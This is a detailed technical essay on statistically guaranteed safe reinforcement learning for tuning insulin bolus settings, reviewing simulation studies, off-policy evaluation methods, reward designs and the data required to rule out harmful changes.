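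If days are independent and each is labeled harmful or not, the binomial distribution gives an exact bound, which is a better option than Hoeffding's inequality or the t-test. After 45 days without harm, it puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful days at 13%, compared with 27% from Hoeffding's inequality and zero from the t-test. The candidate would rightly fail, because 45 days are too few to show that its rate is below 5%.

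Even an exact bound depends on the days being independent, but a week of flu affects seven days in a row. A large dose at dinner can also cause a low after midnight, and a record that starts each day at midnight would count that low under the next day's settings.

### When the algorithm searches for its own candidate

Algorithm 12 can use all its data for every test because the designer fixes the 27 candidates in advance. This suits a doctor with a few ideas for improving the settings. An algorithm that searches freely among all possible ranges considers far more candidates than anyone could list, and the one it picks will have done well on the data partly by luck.

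Suppose 100 candidates are all exactly as harmful as the old policy, and each has its own 45 days of data. On average, the luckiest candidate will look better than the old policy by about 0.37 s. That luck would bias a test on the same 45 days in the candidate's favor, but not a test on new days.

The preprint's Algorithm 11 therefore splits the data in two. It searches the first part for the most promising candidate, then runs the safety test on that candidate using the second part. During the search, it doubles the margin a candidate has to clear, because one that only just passes on the first part will probably fail on the second. Since the final test involves only one candidate, δ doesn't have to be divided among all those the search considered.

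Splitting the data leaves fewer days for each step. If 180 days are divided equally, the test has 90, of which about 22 fall inside a quarter-size range. If the algorithm again bounds the old policy and the candidate separately, the required improvement is about 0.65 s, almost the same as the 0.68 s for a fixed list of 27 candidates. A longer fixed list would require a larger improvement than the split does. But the split also means choosing the candidate from only half the data, so the algorithm may choose a worse one. The test days can be used only once, because an algorithm that retries on them is again picking the luckiest candidate.

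The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial uses the split version, with half the data for each step. When its developers first let the search choose candidate ranges of any size, it shrank the range until only a few days fell inside, presumably ones that had happened to go well. Penalizing small ranges did not fully solve this, so the developers made every candidate a square with a third of the original area and let the search choose only its position.

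The developers simulated 5,000 days (almost 14 years) under the old policy to measure its expected penalty, and their safety test treated the result as a known number. A system for a real patient would have to estimate that penalty from the same few months of data it uses for everything else, and allow for the error in the estimate.

### Using a model that may be wrong

A simulator of the patient can reduce the noise in these estimates without anyone having to trust it. Let m(x) be the penalty that the simulator predicts for a day with settings x, and M its average prediction over the whole candidate range. Instead of averaging the real penalties directly, the algorithm computes

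M + the average of (real penalty − m(x)) over the days inside the range

Suppose the 45 real days averaged a penalty of 0.25. The simulator predicts 0.15 for the settings used on those days and 0.18 for the candidate range as a whole. The estimate is 0.18 + (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.28. The simulator's predictions are much too low, but they indicate that the 45 draws landed on slightly milder settings than usual, so the correction raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.28.

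The prediction m(x) is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the quantity being estimated. If the simulator's predictions are all too low by 0.1, then M is too low by 0.1 and the average difference is too high by 0.1, so the two errors cancel. More complicated errors also cancel on average. The remaining error is noise, which is smaller when the difference between real and predicted penalties varies less than the real penalties do.

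Thomas and colleagues took their control variate from a second virtual patient who responded similarly to adult#003. The best settings for the second patient would have given adult#003 frequent low blood sugar, so the model was unsafe for choosing doses, but it still made the safety test more precise. They report similar though slightly weaker results without the control variate.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) shows that its version of the method removes only the noise that comes from which actions the old policy happened to choose. The variation between days with identical settings remains, and for insulin it is large because meals and absorption differ. A bad enough model can even add noise. The model must also be fitted to data other than the test days. If the developer fits it to the same days, the real penalties will look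 closer to the predictions than they should, and the errors will no longer cancel.

### Where reweighting fails

Importance sampling divides by the probability that the old policy chose a setting, so it can't evaluate settings with a probability of zero. If someone has used a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5 every day for five years, their records contain no information about any other pair. The method therefore can't use the data that most pump users already have. It needs months of data in which the software deliberately varies the settings, including some days with settings that turn out to be bad.

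Settings that the old policy rarely chose are almost as much of a problem. If a candidate relies on a setting that the old policy used on one day in 100, those few days get very large weights, and one unusual day can determine the result.

More random choices per day also leave fewer old days that fit the new settings. Algorithm 12 makes one random choice a day, so each day has one weight. If the software drew new settings before each of three meals, each day's weight would be the product of three weights, one per draw. All three draws would land in a quarter-size range on only one day in 64, or about three days in 180.

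A controller that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Suppose each is a choice between two doses, which the old policy picks equally often and the new one picks 55% and 45% of the time. Each decision's weight, the new policy's probability of choosing that dose divided by the old policy's, is then either 1.1 or 0.9. A day's weight is the product of all 288, and these products vary so much between days that, by a standard approximation, 180 days of old data are about as informative as 10 days collected under the new policy. With a 60–40 split, they are less informative than one day. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) derives the general result that the error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

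Setting CR and CF once a day avoids this problem, and the preprint gives this as one reason for the design. With this design, the method as described can test daily settings for a bolus formula but not a neural network that chooses every dose.

Importance sampling also requires the old policy's probability of choosing each setting. These probabilities are known exactly when software draws the settings. Hospital records show which doses doctors and nurses chose, but not how likely they were to choose others. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) lists this requirement among the main weaknesses of importance sampling.

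A researcher can estimate the missing probabilities from the records. Hanna, Niekum and Stone found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) that estimated probabilities often give smaller errors than the true ones. The earlier example helps to explain why. Of the 180 days, 54 were inside the candidate range, so the estimated probability of a day inside is 54 / 180, or 0.3. Each of those days gets a weight of 1 / 0.3 instead of 4, and the result is again their plain average.

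But the researcher has to know what the doses depended on. A nurse who notices that a patient is sweating may reduce the insulin because she suspects the patient's glucose is about to fall too low. If the sweating isn't recorded, the data show only reduced doses followed by low glucose, and an algorithm could treat the smaller doses as the cause. Statisticians call this problem unmeasured confounding, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

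### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation can give an estimate from hospital records without knowing how likely the staff were to choose each dosing action. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, use it on intravenous insulin in intensive care. Their dataset, from one US institution, has 376,310 dosing decisions for 12,209 patients. At each glucose measurement, the staff decide whether to keep the infusion rate, change it or stop the infusion. Frost and Harris chose fitted Q-evaluation because the policy behind those decisions is complex and unknown.

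Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced the method. It fits a function Q(state, dose) that predicts the total future cost of giving a certain dose in a certain state and following the new policy from then on. The fitting goes in rounds:

1. Start with an arbitrary function Q.
2. For each recorded decision, take the cost that followed. Look up the state the patient reached next, find the dose the new policy would give there, and add the current Q's prediction for that state and dose. (Costs further in the future usually count for less.)
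3. Fit a new Q that predicts these totals from the original states and doses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and then average Q over the patients' starting states, using the new policy's doses.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL, a nurse raises the infusion rate, and the next reading is 110. The method takes the penalty for that reading from the record. At 110 the nurse kept the rate, but the new policy would have lowered it, so the method adds the penalty it predicts would follow from lowering it. Each round extends the prediction by one more decision. The method never divides by the probability of the nurse's choice or multiplies weights together.

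The method depends instead on the regression being right about doses the staff did not give. If no nurse ever kept a high rate at a glucose of 80, Q's prediction for that combination is extrapolated from other combinations. An overly optimistic prediction enters the totals in step 2, and later rounds spread it to earlier decisions. Frost and Harris name this extrapolation as a limitation, along with unmeasured confounding.

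A t-test's margin covers only noise around an estimate that is correct on average, but fitted Q-evaluation can be wrong on average. Le and colleagues prove a bound on its error, but if the chosen family of functions doesn't contain the true costs, the bound includes an extra term for the mismatch. Jiang and Li point out that such a mismatch is in general impossible to estimate from data. If a developer put the estimate into a safety test and subtracted a margin for noise, the chance of a wrong result could be above δ by a large and unknown amount.

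Better regression may reduce the error, but no method is obviously best. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared a wide range of estimators, and its findings contradict several common beliefs about which kind works best.

Frost and Harris tested their evaluation method on the clinicians' own decisions and on a model trained to imitate them, and in both cases the predictions came close to the true results. These two policies are easy to evaluate because the records contain many examples of the doses they give. The method also predicted that every policy produced by reinforcement learning would beat the clinicians. Those policies may be better, or the regression may overestimate how well doses that the staff seldom gave would work. It isn't possible to tell which from the records alone.

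## Did the guarantee hold on simulated patients?

A simulator can show what would have happened under a policy that nobody used, which hospital records cannot. After an algorithm proposes new settings for a virtual patient, a researcher can run that patient on them for hundreds of days and measure episodes of low blood sugar directly, then repeat the process with new records to count how often the algorithm makes a mistake. Thomas and colleagues did this in the preprint and, with more patients, in the supplement to the *Science* paper.

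### The experiment on adult#003

The main test patient was adult#003 in T1DMS, the commercial version of the UVA/Padova simulator. This virtual adult ate three randomly sized meals a day at random times and kept the same basal dose throughout. Each morning the software drew a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. For adult#003, CR matters much more than CF, and its best values are near 10. Lows are frequent at a CR of 8.5. They disappear well above 10, but high readings become more common.

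The algorithm chose among the 27 smaller ranges, with δ = 0.05. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials with records of 5 days to a year. They scored each range the algorithm returned by simulating 500 more days under it.

A comparison algorithm used the same candidates, clinician-set range and importance sampling, but had no safety constraint. It returned the candidate with the best estimated score. That score already accounted for low blood glucose, since it penalized a low reading twice as heavily as a high one at the same distance from 108 mg/dL.

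The comparison algorithm changed the settings every time, even with only 5 days of data. With short records, it often chose a range that increased the low-glucose penalty. Sometimes its choice lowered the score it was trying to maximize, so Thomas and colleagues doubt that a heavier penalty for lows would solve the problem. The constrained algorithm made its first changes after about a month of data, and none of its changes in the 200 trials increased the low-glucose penalty.

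| Result on adult#003 | Preprint (2017) | *Science* (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained algorithm makes its first changes | about 1 month | about 1 month |
| Constrained algorithm makes changes frequently | 100–150 days | about 75 days |
| Constrained algorithm makes a change in (almost) every trial | almost every trial at 6 months | every trial at 5 months |
| Harmful changes by the constrained algorithm | none | none |
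| Comparison algorithm is safe in at least 95% of trials | from about 75 days | from about 75 days |

The 2019 results in *Science* are more favorable than those in the preprint. In the preprint, the constrained algorithm started making frequent changes 25 to 75 days after the comparison algorithm became reasonably safe, and Thomas and colleagues described this lag as the trade-off for the guarantee. In *Science* the lag has almost disappeared. The initial policy's average score also changed from −0.115 to −0.1116, so the team probably reran the simulations. The timing in *Science* is a little vague, because the supplement equates 5 months with "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six months.

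The preprint also suggested that the comparison algorithm's choices could triple the patient's five-year mortality. That estimate comes from research on severe hypoglycemia, but the experiment measured a penalty on every reading below 108 mg/dL. The caption of the matching figure in *Science* omits the claim.

Under the initial policy, adult#003 spent 1.02% of the time at or below 70 mg/dL, about 15 minutes a day. Every change the constrained algorithm made reduced that time. Mean glucose started at 111.63 mg/dL and rose slightly, as did the time at or above 180 mg/dL. The supplement gives the initial time above 180 as 0.0583%, less than a minute a day. This may be a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake, which would make it 84 minutes a day. The graph's axis runs only from 0.0565 to 0.0585, so the relative change was small either way.

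### Did the clinician's range do the work?

Thomas and colleagues argue that the clinician-set range alone did not keep adult#003 safe, because the comparison algorithm was limited to the same range and still did harm. They add that a doctor who already knew the best settings would not need an algorithm to tune them.

Their argument is sound, but the clinician's range did limit how bad a wrong choice could be. The supplement plots the comparison algorithm's time at or below 70 on a scale that ends at 2%, or 29 minutes a day. Thomas and colleagues also mapped a much wider set of values, with CR from 5 to 50 and CF from 1 to 31. Judging by the maps' color scales, the worst low-glucose penalty in the wider set is roughly ten times the worst one inside the clinician's range, so an algorithm free to choose from that set could have done far more damage.

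The comparison algorithm would also have met the 5% limit for adult#003 if it had made no changes for the first 75 days. But nobody would have known to wait 75 days without running the simulation, and for some constraints no wait is long enough. In a separate run, Thomas and colleagues required that time at or above 180 not increase. The comparison algorithm still increased it after a year of data, because fewer lows with slightly more highs gave it a better score.

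The initial policy was easy to beat because it drew settings at random from a range that included bad ones. If any such range is divided into four equal quarters, at least one must have an average penalty no higher than the whole range's, so a safe choice always exists if the 27 candidates include four such quarters. A doctor would normally prescribe one CR and one CF. The middle of this range is a CR of 9.75 and a CF of 12.5, very close to the pair that Thomas and colleagues describe as near-optimal, 10 and 12.5. A doctor who picked the middle might have done about as well as the algorithm, without months of random settings. The experiment shows that the algorithm can safely narrow a range, but not that it can improve on a sensible fixed prescription.

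### Other constraints and other virtual adults

The *Science* supplement reports several more experiments, each with 32 trials per patient. In one, the constraint was the share of time at or below 70 mg/dL instead of the graded penalty. The algorithm needed more data, probably because only readings at or below 70 count towards this measure, while every reading below 108 adds to the penalty. The rate of harmful changes stayed well below 5%.

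With the constraint on high glucose, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial on adult#003. Thomas and colleagues call this ideal behavior because they checked that each of the 27 candidates would either increase time at or above 180 or worsen the overall score. But the algorithm never checks that a new policy scores better than the old one, so it was allowed to return a candidate that reduced highs by causing more lows. It probably returned none because time at or above 180 barely differed between candidates, so none could pass the statistical test. With much more data, one of them might have passed. Constraining only high glucose therefore doesn't ensure that the algorithm will prevent lows.

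Another experiment started adult#003 from a much worse range, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10. These settings give too little insulin for meals and a very large correction when glucose is high. For 60 g of carbohydrate, the meal dose is only 2 to 3 units, but a glucose 72 mg/dL above target adds 7.2 to 14.4 units. The patient had both high and low glucose. The algorithm needed little data to find changes that reduced both, and it made no harmful changes.

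Thomas and colleagues also ran all four constraints on each of the ten adults in T1DMS. They kept the CR and CF ranges from the main experiment, although these suited some adults poorly. The rate of harmful changes was again well below 5% in every case, while the comparison algorithm often made harmful changes. For eight of the ten adults, the high-glucose constraint usually led to No Solution Found. These runs matter because results from adult#003 alone might depend on some peculiarity of that patient. But all ten adults are sets of values for the same equations, so testing on them cannot reveal an error in the equations.

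### The Seldonian Toolkit's example

The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial repeats the exercise with adult#008 in simglucose, the free approximation of the older simulator. It uses the version of the algorithm that splits its data, with CR ranging from 5 to 15 and CF from 15 to 25. CF has a stronger effect than CR for this patient, unlike for adult#003.

The developers ran 100 trials at each of ten record lengths, from about 2 days to 2,500, and checked every returned policy on 2,000 new simulated days. The algorithm made its first changes with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days, almost three years, to make one in every trial. None of its changes broke the constraint, while some of the comparison algorithm's did, with records of up to 100 days.

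These times are approximate because the code tests record lengths that are far apart. It tests about 540 days and then about 1,160, so the point at which the algorithm always found a change could be anywhere between them.

Several differences could explain why this took so much longer than the 5 months in *Science*. Splitting the data leaves half as many days for the safety test, and only about a third of those fall inside a candidate range. The example also has no control variate to reduce noise, and its fifth-power penalty for lows means a few days with severe lows can dominate the average.

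The initial policy in this example was very dangerous. Its average low-glucose penalty was 5.4, equivalent to spending about four and a half hours of every day at 36 mg/dL, the lowest reading the simulation allows, which has a penalty of 29. A new policy could therefore satisfy the constraint and still leave the patient at 36 for four hours a day. The simulation also stops if glucose falls below 36 or rises above 350 and gives the rest of that day the maximum penalty, so a day that ends because of *high* glucose also gets a large low-glucose penalty.

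The developers picked adult#008 because it was stable. Many of simglucose's 30 patients reached impossible glucose values within a few hours at every reasonable combination of CR and CF, which would have left the algorithm nothing to improve. The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial ends by claiming that the approach works for the simulator's other patients, but it gives results only for adult#008. The claim is hard to accept without more evidence because many of those patients were unstable.

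The developers settled on candidate ranges of a fixed size after earlier versions overfitted. They probably made this change using adult#008. If so, the final results are not a fresh test of the design, and testing it on a patient not used in development would avoid this problem.

The tutorial describes the example as a proof of concept. It says that medical researchers should carry out any real application, with proper safety measures and ethical approval, and that individuals should not change their own treatment based on the example.

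### How much zero failures can prove

A run of trials without a failure puts an upper limit on the true failure rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If n independent trials all succeed, the 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 200 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1.5%. If the true rate were 1.5%, 200 successes in a row would occur about once in 20 attempts. For the 100 trials in the Seldonian Toolkit example, the limit is 3.0%. Both results therefore support a failure rate below the permitted 5% for those particular patients, at each record length tested.

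A set of 32 trials is too small to show on its own that the failure rate is below 5%. Even with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 8.9%, and it takes 59 trials without a failure to bring that limit below 5%. The results for the ten adults are reassuring mainly because they all agree.

These rates also count No Solution Found as a success. If the algorithm changed the settings in only 20 of 200 trials with short records, and none of the changes was harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 1.5% across all trials but 14% across the 20 changes. A patient whose settings have just changed would probably care more about the 14%. The evidence is much stronger for long records, where the algorithm made a change in every trial.

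The constrained algorithm made no harmful changes on adult#003, partly because of the control variate. Without it, the algorithm sometimes made harmful changes, though at a rate Thomas and colleagues put well below 5%. The control variate came from another virtual patient, so the model and the patient shared equations. A developer would be unlikely to have such a close model of a real person.

These simulations satisfy most of the guarantee's assumptions by design. The patient's body stays the same throughout. In the Seldonian Toolkit code, every day begins with a reset, so a bad night can't affect the next morning, and the days are independent, as the t-test requires. The main assumption left to test is that averages of skewed daily penalties are close enough to normal. The low failure rates suggest that they were here, but they don't show whether the guarantee would hold on a real record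 in which illness, changing habits or a failing sensor affects many days in a row.

### What the simulations leave out

Thomas and colleagues mention that the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials. According to Visentin and colleagues, however, that acceptance covered only single meals, because the virtual patients' insulin sensitivity stayed the same all day. The experiment gave three meals a day and used one CR for all of them, so it doesn't account for any change in the right CR between breakfast and dinner.

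The bolus formula was also simpler than one for clinical use. It ignored insulin on board, the insulin still active from earlier doses, so it could stack doses. Thomas and colleagues say that a real application would probably account for insulin on board and physical activity, and might also adjust the basal rate and the glucose target. With each addition, the algorithm would have to learn more from the same number of days.

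Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* (2019) describes a test on an "automated insulin pump". UMass Amherst more precisely calls the tested part a bolus calculator within a pump. The algorithm adjusted two numbers in a formula for three meals a day, while a closed-loop system may adjust insulin delivery every five minutes. None of these experiments tested a Seldonian algorithm on closed-loop decisions.

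The toolkit example partly replicates the original result, with a different simulator, patient and version of the algorithm. But it comes from the same university, so it is not an independent check. Other groups can run one, because Thomas and colleagues published their data and the source code for all their experiments. A useful check would start from a doctor's actual fixed settings and let one day affect the next. Stanford News reported in 2019 that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on people.

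## How much glucose control and time does the guarantee cost?

Giving less insulin reduces lows and increases highs, so a guarantee against lows can make overall glucose control worse. The guarantee also takes time, because the patient stays on the old settings until the data justify new ones.

For adult#003, the best CR is close to values that cause frequent lows, so Thomas and colleagues recommend erring on the larger side.

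The glucose target is part of the reason. Starting from 108 mg/dL, glucose counts as low after a fall of 38 mg/dL but counts as high only after a rise of 72. With a CF of 12.5, about 3 surplus units of insulin cause a low, while a high requires a shortfall of almost 6 units.

Without a clinician-set range, a CR of 50 would satisfy a constraint that only limits lows. The dose for a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate would then be 1.2 units instead of the 6 units given at a CR of 10, which would leave glucose about 60 mg/dL higher. Software that tunes insulin therefore needs a way to weigh highs against lows.

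### Putting a price on lows

Most reinforcement learning studies combine the two harms in a single reward:

reward = −(w × harm from lows + harm from highs)

The weight w sets how the software trades harm from lows against harm from highs. If w is 10, the software accepts one more unit of harm from lows whenever that removes more than ten units of harm from highs.

Published exchange rates between lows and highs vary a lot. In *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*, Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues (2025) weight lows by 10 and highs by 1 for type 1 diabetes, as Daskalaki and colleagues did. They reverse the weights for type 2 diabetes, where they mainly want to reduce highs. A doctor can't tell the real exchange rate from these weights, because both harms are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before the weights are applied, so a weight of 10 doesn't mean that 1 mg/dL too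 low counts as much as 10 mg/dL too high.

Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, take their reward from the Magni risk function, a formula for the clinical risk of a glucose reading G in mg/dL:

risk = 10 × (3.5506 × ((ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL and rises much faster below that level than above it. The reward is the negative of the risk, so it is never positive, and a policy could increase its total reward by driving glucose out of the physically possible range, which ends the simulation early. Emerson and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 100,000 for any reading below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

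Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, use

reward = −((G − 120) / 120)² if G is between 80 and 180, and −10 otherwise

The lowest reward inside the range is −0.25, at 180. Every reading outside the range gets −10, so 40 is treated the same as 79, 181 or 400. A policy can therefore increase its total reward by replacing two hours at 185 with one hour at 40, although the hour at 40 is far more dangerous. Bringing out-of-range glucose closer to the range also doesn't improve the reward unless it gets all the way back.

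One way to compare the rewards is to ask which high reading gets the same penalty as a given low one.

| Reward | Same penalty as 70 mg/dL | Same penalty as 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, preprint | 162 | 185 |
| Seldonian Toolkit tutorial | 194 | 315 |
| Emerson and colleagues | 280 | 368 |
| Deng and colleagues | any reading above 180 | any reading above 180 |

The reward in the preprint penalizes a clinically serious low no more than a reading just outside the normal range. This may help explain why the comparison algorithm, which was guided only by this reward, so often increased lows.

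Emerson and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both use offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of records without trying out doses. The main danger is that the program overestimates how well doses missing from the records would work. Emerson and colleagues tested three algorithms that counter this by staying close to the recorded doses. One chooses only among doses similar to those in the data, another lowers its estimates for unfamiliar doses, and the third adds a penalty for departing from the recorded dose. None sets a limit on low blood glucose.

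In 30 simulated patients, offline learning kept glucose in range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest existing method. That is a gain of about 53 minutes a day, without more lows. Children gained about an hour and a half a day, according to Robohub's *Machine-learning method used for self-driving cars could improve lives* (2023). Training needed less than a tenth of the data that trial-and-error methods use. But Emerson and colleagues only observed afterwards that lows had not increased, on average and in a simulator, and the method had no safeguard against a policy that caused more.

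The evidence from Deng and colleagues is weaker. They fitted a model to the records of each of six real patients and ran the learned policies on those models. Time with glucose between 80 and 180 mg/dL increased for all six. Most of the six had repeated highs and only one had a short period of lows, so a policy could do well mainly by giving more insulin. The data were also hourly, which can hide a short low. They capped insulin at 5.4 units an hour to prevent overdoses, but a pump running at that rate would deliver about 130 units a day, three times what the average simulated adult needs.

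A user could try to prevent lows by raising the penalty weight, but nobody knows in advance how high it has to be. Thomas and colleagues show this with their artificial task of predicting job applicants' aptitude. A weight between 4 and 5 kept unfairness within the chosen limit on average. Halving the weight broke the limit, and doubling it made the predictions less accurate than necessary. They could find the right value only because they had far more data than a real user would.

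### Capping the average harm

A doctor may find it easier to set a limit, such as 15 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, than a price. A constrained Markov decision process allows this. It is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning with a limit on expected cost added. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to diabetes in this form:

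maximize E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the patient's state at time t, aₜ is the action, R is the reward and C is the cost, for instance minutes with glucose below 70 mg/dL. The factor γ gives less weight to the distant future, E is the expected value, and d is the limit.

Most programs solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which turns the limit back into a price:

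maximize over policies, and minimize over λ ≥ 0: E[Σ γᵗ R] − λ × (E[Σ γᵗ C] − d)

The program trains the policy for a while with the current λ, measures the cost and then adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + α × (measured cost − d), but never below 0

Suppose the limit is 15 minutes a day and the step size α is 0.02. If the current policy causes 25 minutes of lows, λ rises by 0.2 and the penalty for lows grows. If a later policy causes 10 minutes, λ falls by 0.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method for simulated treatments. It limits the average cost over a course of treatment and updates λ after each batch of simulated runs.

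λ tends to overshoot. It keeps rising as long as lows exceed the limit, even when they are already falling fast. By the time they fall to the 15-minute limit, λ may be so high that the policy gives too little insulin. Then λ comes down and the lows return. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the update works like the part of a PID controller that responds to accumulated error, and they damp the swings by adding the other two parts. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the same problem. The swings are harmless in a simulator, but each one could give a real patient weeks of extra lows.

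Even when Lagrangian training stabilizes, it doesn't provide a guarantee from finite data. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method converges to the best policy in the limit of infinite data. With a few months of data, the measured time low is noisy, and the update doesn't account for this. The best policy is usually at the limit, because using up the permitted lows allows better control of highs. If the measured time low is exactly 15 minutes and the errors are symmetric, the true value is above 15 in about half of cases. A safety test with δ = 0.05 would require the measured value to be below the limit by a margin. Lagrangian training also always returns a policy, even when the evidence for it is poor.

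An average limit, like the averaged penalty in the insulin constraint, lets good days make up for bad ones. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that meeting several limits exactly sometimes requires a policy that randomizes its actions. The expected cost is an average over the patients used in training, and Kwon and colleagues found that policies from eight such algorithms often broke the safety limits on unseen simulated patients.

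A penalty can be combined with a safety test. Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students and required the average errors for men and women to differ by no more than 0.05 grade points. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the difference was 0.26 without a safety test and 0.03 with one, and adding the test made the predictions only slightly less accurate. The same combination could suit daily insulin settings, where the penalty would guide the search and the test would determine whether to use the result.

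### How long the patient waits

The safety test's margin shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so halving it takes four times as many days. In the earlier case with 180 days and 27 candidate ranges, a candidate's low-glucose penalty had to be 45% below the old policy's to pass. The table applies the same calculation to smaller improvements.

| Reduction the candidate has to show | Days of data needed |
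|---|---|
| 45% | 180 (6 months) |
| 30% | about 390 (13 months) |
| 20% | about 860 (2.4 years) |
| 10% | about 3,400 (9 years) |

These are the reductions that have to appear in the data. A candidate that truly reduces the penalty by 30% will look better than that in some records and worse in others, so after 13 months it has only about an even chance of passing. The algorithm can find large improvements in a reasonable time, but fine-tuning would take years, and the patient's body will probably have changed by then.

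Meanwhile, any harm from the old settings continues. For adult#003, whose initial policy caused about 15 minutes of low glucose a day, that is 44 hours over six months. If a better range would have halved that time, waiting caused 22 avoidable hours of low glucose. The guarantee doesn't limit the chance of missing a good change like this, because it covers only the chance of making a harmful one.

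How much this wait matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. The lag behind the unconstrained algorithm was modest in the original experiment, and a doctor can still change the settings at any time, since No Solution Found only stops the software. But Thomas and colleagues suggest automatic tuning partly for people who can't see a diabetologist regularly. These people may have nobody to correct poor settings while the software waits.

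Thomas and colleagues discuss a weaker rule that would let the algorithm return a policy sooner. It could return a policy unless someone could use the same data to show, with high confidence, that the policy is harmful. With very little data, almost any policy would pass. They decided against the rule because it gives little information about how likely harm is. For a patient whose current settings are clearly bad, though, a doctor might reasonably prefer something closer to this rule, at least within a narrow range set by a clinician.

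### Stricter demands

Reducing δ makes No Solution Found more likely, but the number of days required grows much more slowly than δ shrinks. In the example with 27 candidates, a δ of 0.005 requires about 50% more days than a δ of 0.05. A δ of 0.0005, which lowers the limit on harmful changes a hundredfold, requires roughly twice as many as 0.05 does. These figures assume normally distributed averages, and that assumption is least reliable in the far tails of the distribution, which determine the result when δ is this small.

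Each extra constraint makes a good candidate less likely to pass. If it has a 70% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 49% chance of passing both. Splitting δ between the tests lowers that chance further because it makes each test stricter.

When one constraint covers lows and the other covers highs, there may be no new settings that satisfy both. If the old settings already strike the best balance the formula allows, every change makes either lows or highs worse, so No Solution Found is the right answer no matter how long the record is.

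A doctor can loosen a constraint by adding an allowance ε:

g(θ) = L(θ) − L(θ₀) − ε

An allowance, ε, lets the new policy cause slightly more low glucose than the old one. It also makes the test easier to pass, since a candidate no longer has to look much better than the old policy to show that it isn't worse. With only 180 days of data, though, a candidate exactly as good as the old policy would have an even chance of passing only if ε were about 45% of the old policy's penalty, which few doctors would accept.

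### Events too rare to test

The events doctors fear most are the hardest to test for because they are rare. Suppose a doctor wants to show with 95% confidence that a new policy causes a severe low, in which the patient needs someone else's help, on fewer than 1 in 3,650 days (once in ten years). After n days without a severe low, the 95% upper limit on the daily risk is about 3/n. Getting this limit below 1 in 3,650 takes about 10,950 days, or 30 years, without one.

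All of those days have to come from the new settings. If those settings cover a quarter of the range the software samples at random, collecting the data takes 120 years. One severe low during data collection raises the requirement from 10,950 days to about 17,300. Even a policy that averages one severe low per 100 years has a 26% chance of causing at least one in the first 10,950 days. After 180 days without a severe low, the doctor can rule out only rates above about one per 60 days.

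Testing a policy takes much less time if the test measures time below 54 or 70 mg/dL instead of severe lows, which are rarer. This assumes that whatever reduces time below the threshold also reduces severe lows. That is plausible if the policy gives less insulin at every meal, but doubtful if it gives less at meals and more overnight, because it could prevent many mild lows while causing a few dangerous ones during sleep. Lying on the sensor can also produce a false low, so a change in how someone sleeps could look like a change in safety.

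The closer the common measure is to the rare event, the fewer readings count towards it, so part of the delay returns. This happened in the *Science* experiments that constrained time at or below 70.

The other option is to pool patients. If 1,000 people use the new policy for 11 days each, they provide 11,000 days of data. The result describes their average risk, which may differ from any one patient's. Suppose 990 of them never have severe lows and the other ten have one every 100 days. The average is one severe low per 10,000 patient-days, well under the limit, even though ten people are in serious danger. A statistical model can estimate how much risk varies between patients and what each patient's own risk is, but those estimates depend on the model being right about unusual patients, for whom there is little data.

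Pooling also requires everyone to use the same policy. If the software gives each person different settings, pooling their data tests how the software chooses settings. That would be useful to a manufacturer or a regulator, but a particular patient couldn't learn from it whether a CR of 9 is safe.

### When better control costs few lows

The conflict is strongest when the software can only raise or lower one setting. If the old settings are bad in several ways, or if the software can give more insulin at one time of day and less at another, both highs and lows can become less frequent. Panagiotou and colleagues simulated 202 adults, half with type 1 and half with type 2 diabetes, using a program that adjusted the basal dose and each meal's bolus separately. Compared with a standard dose calculator, the program increased time in range and reduced time both above and below it.

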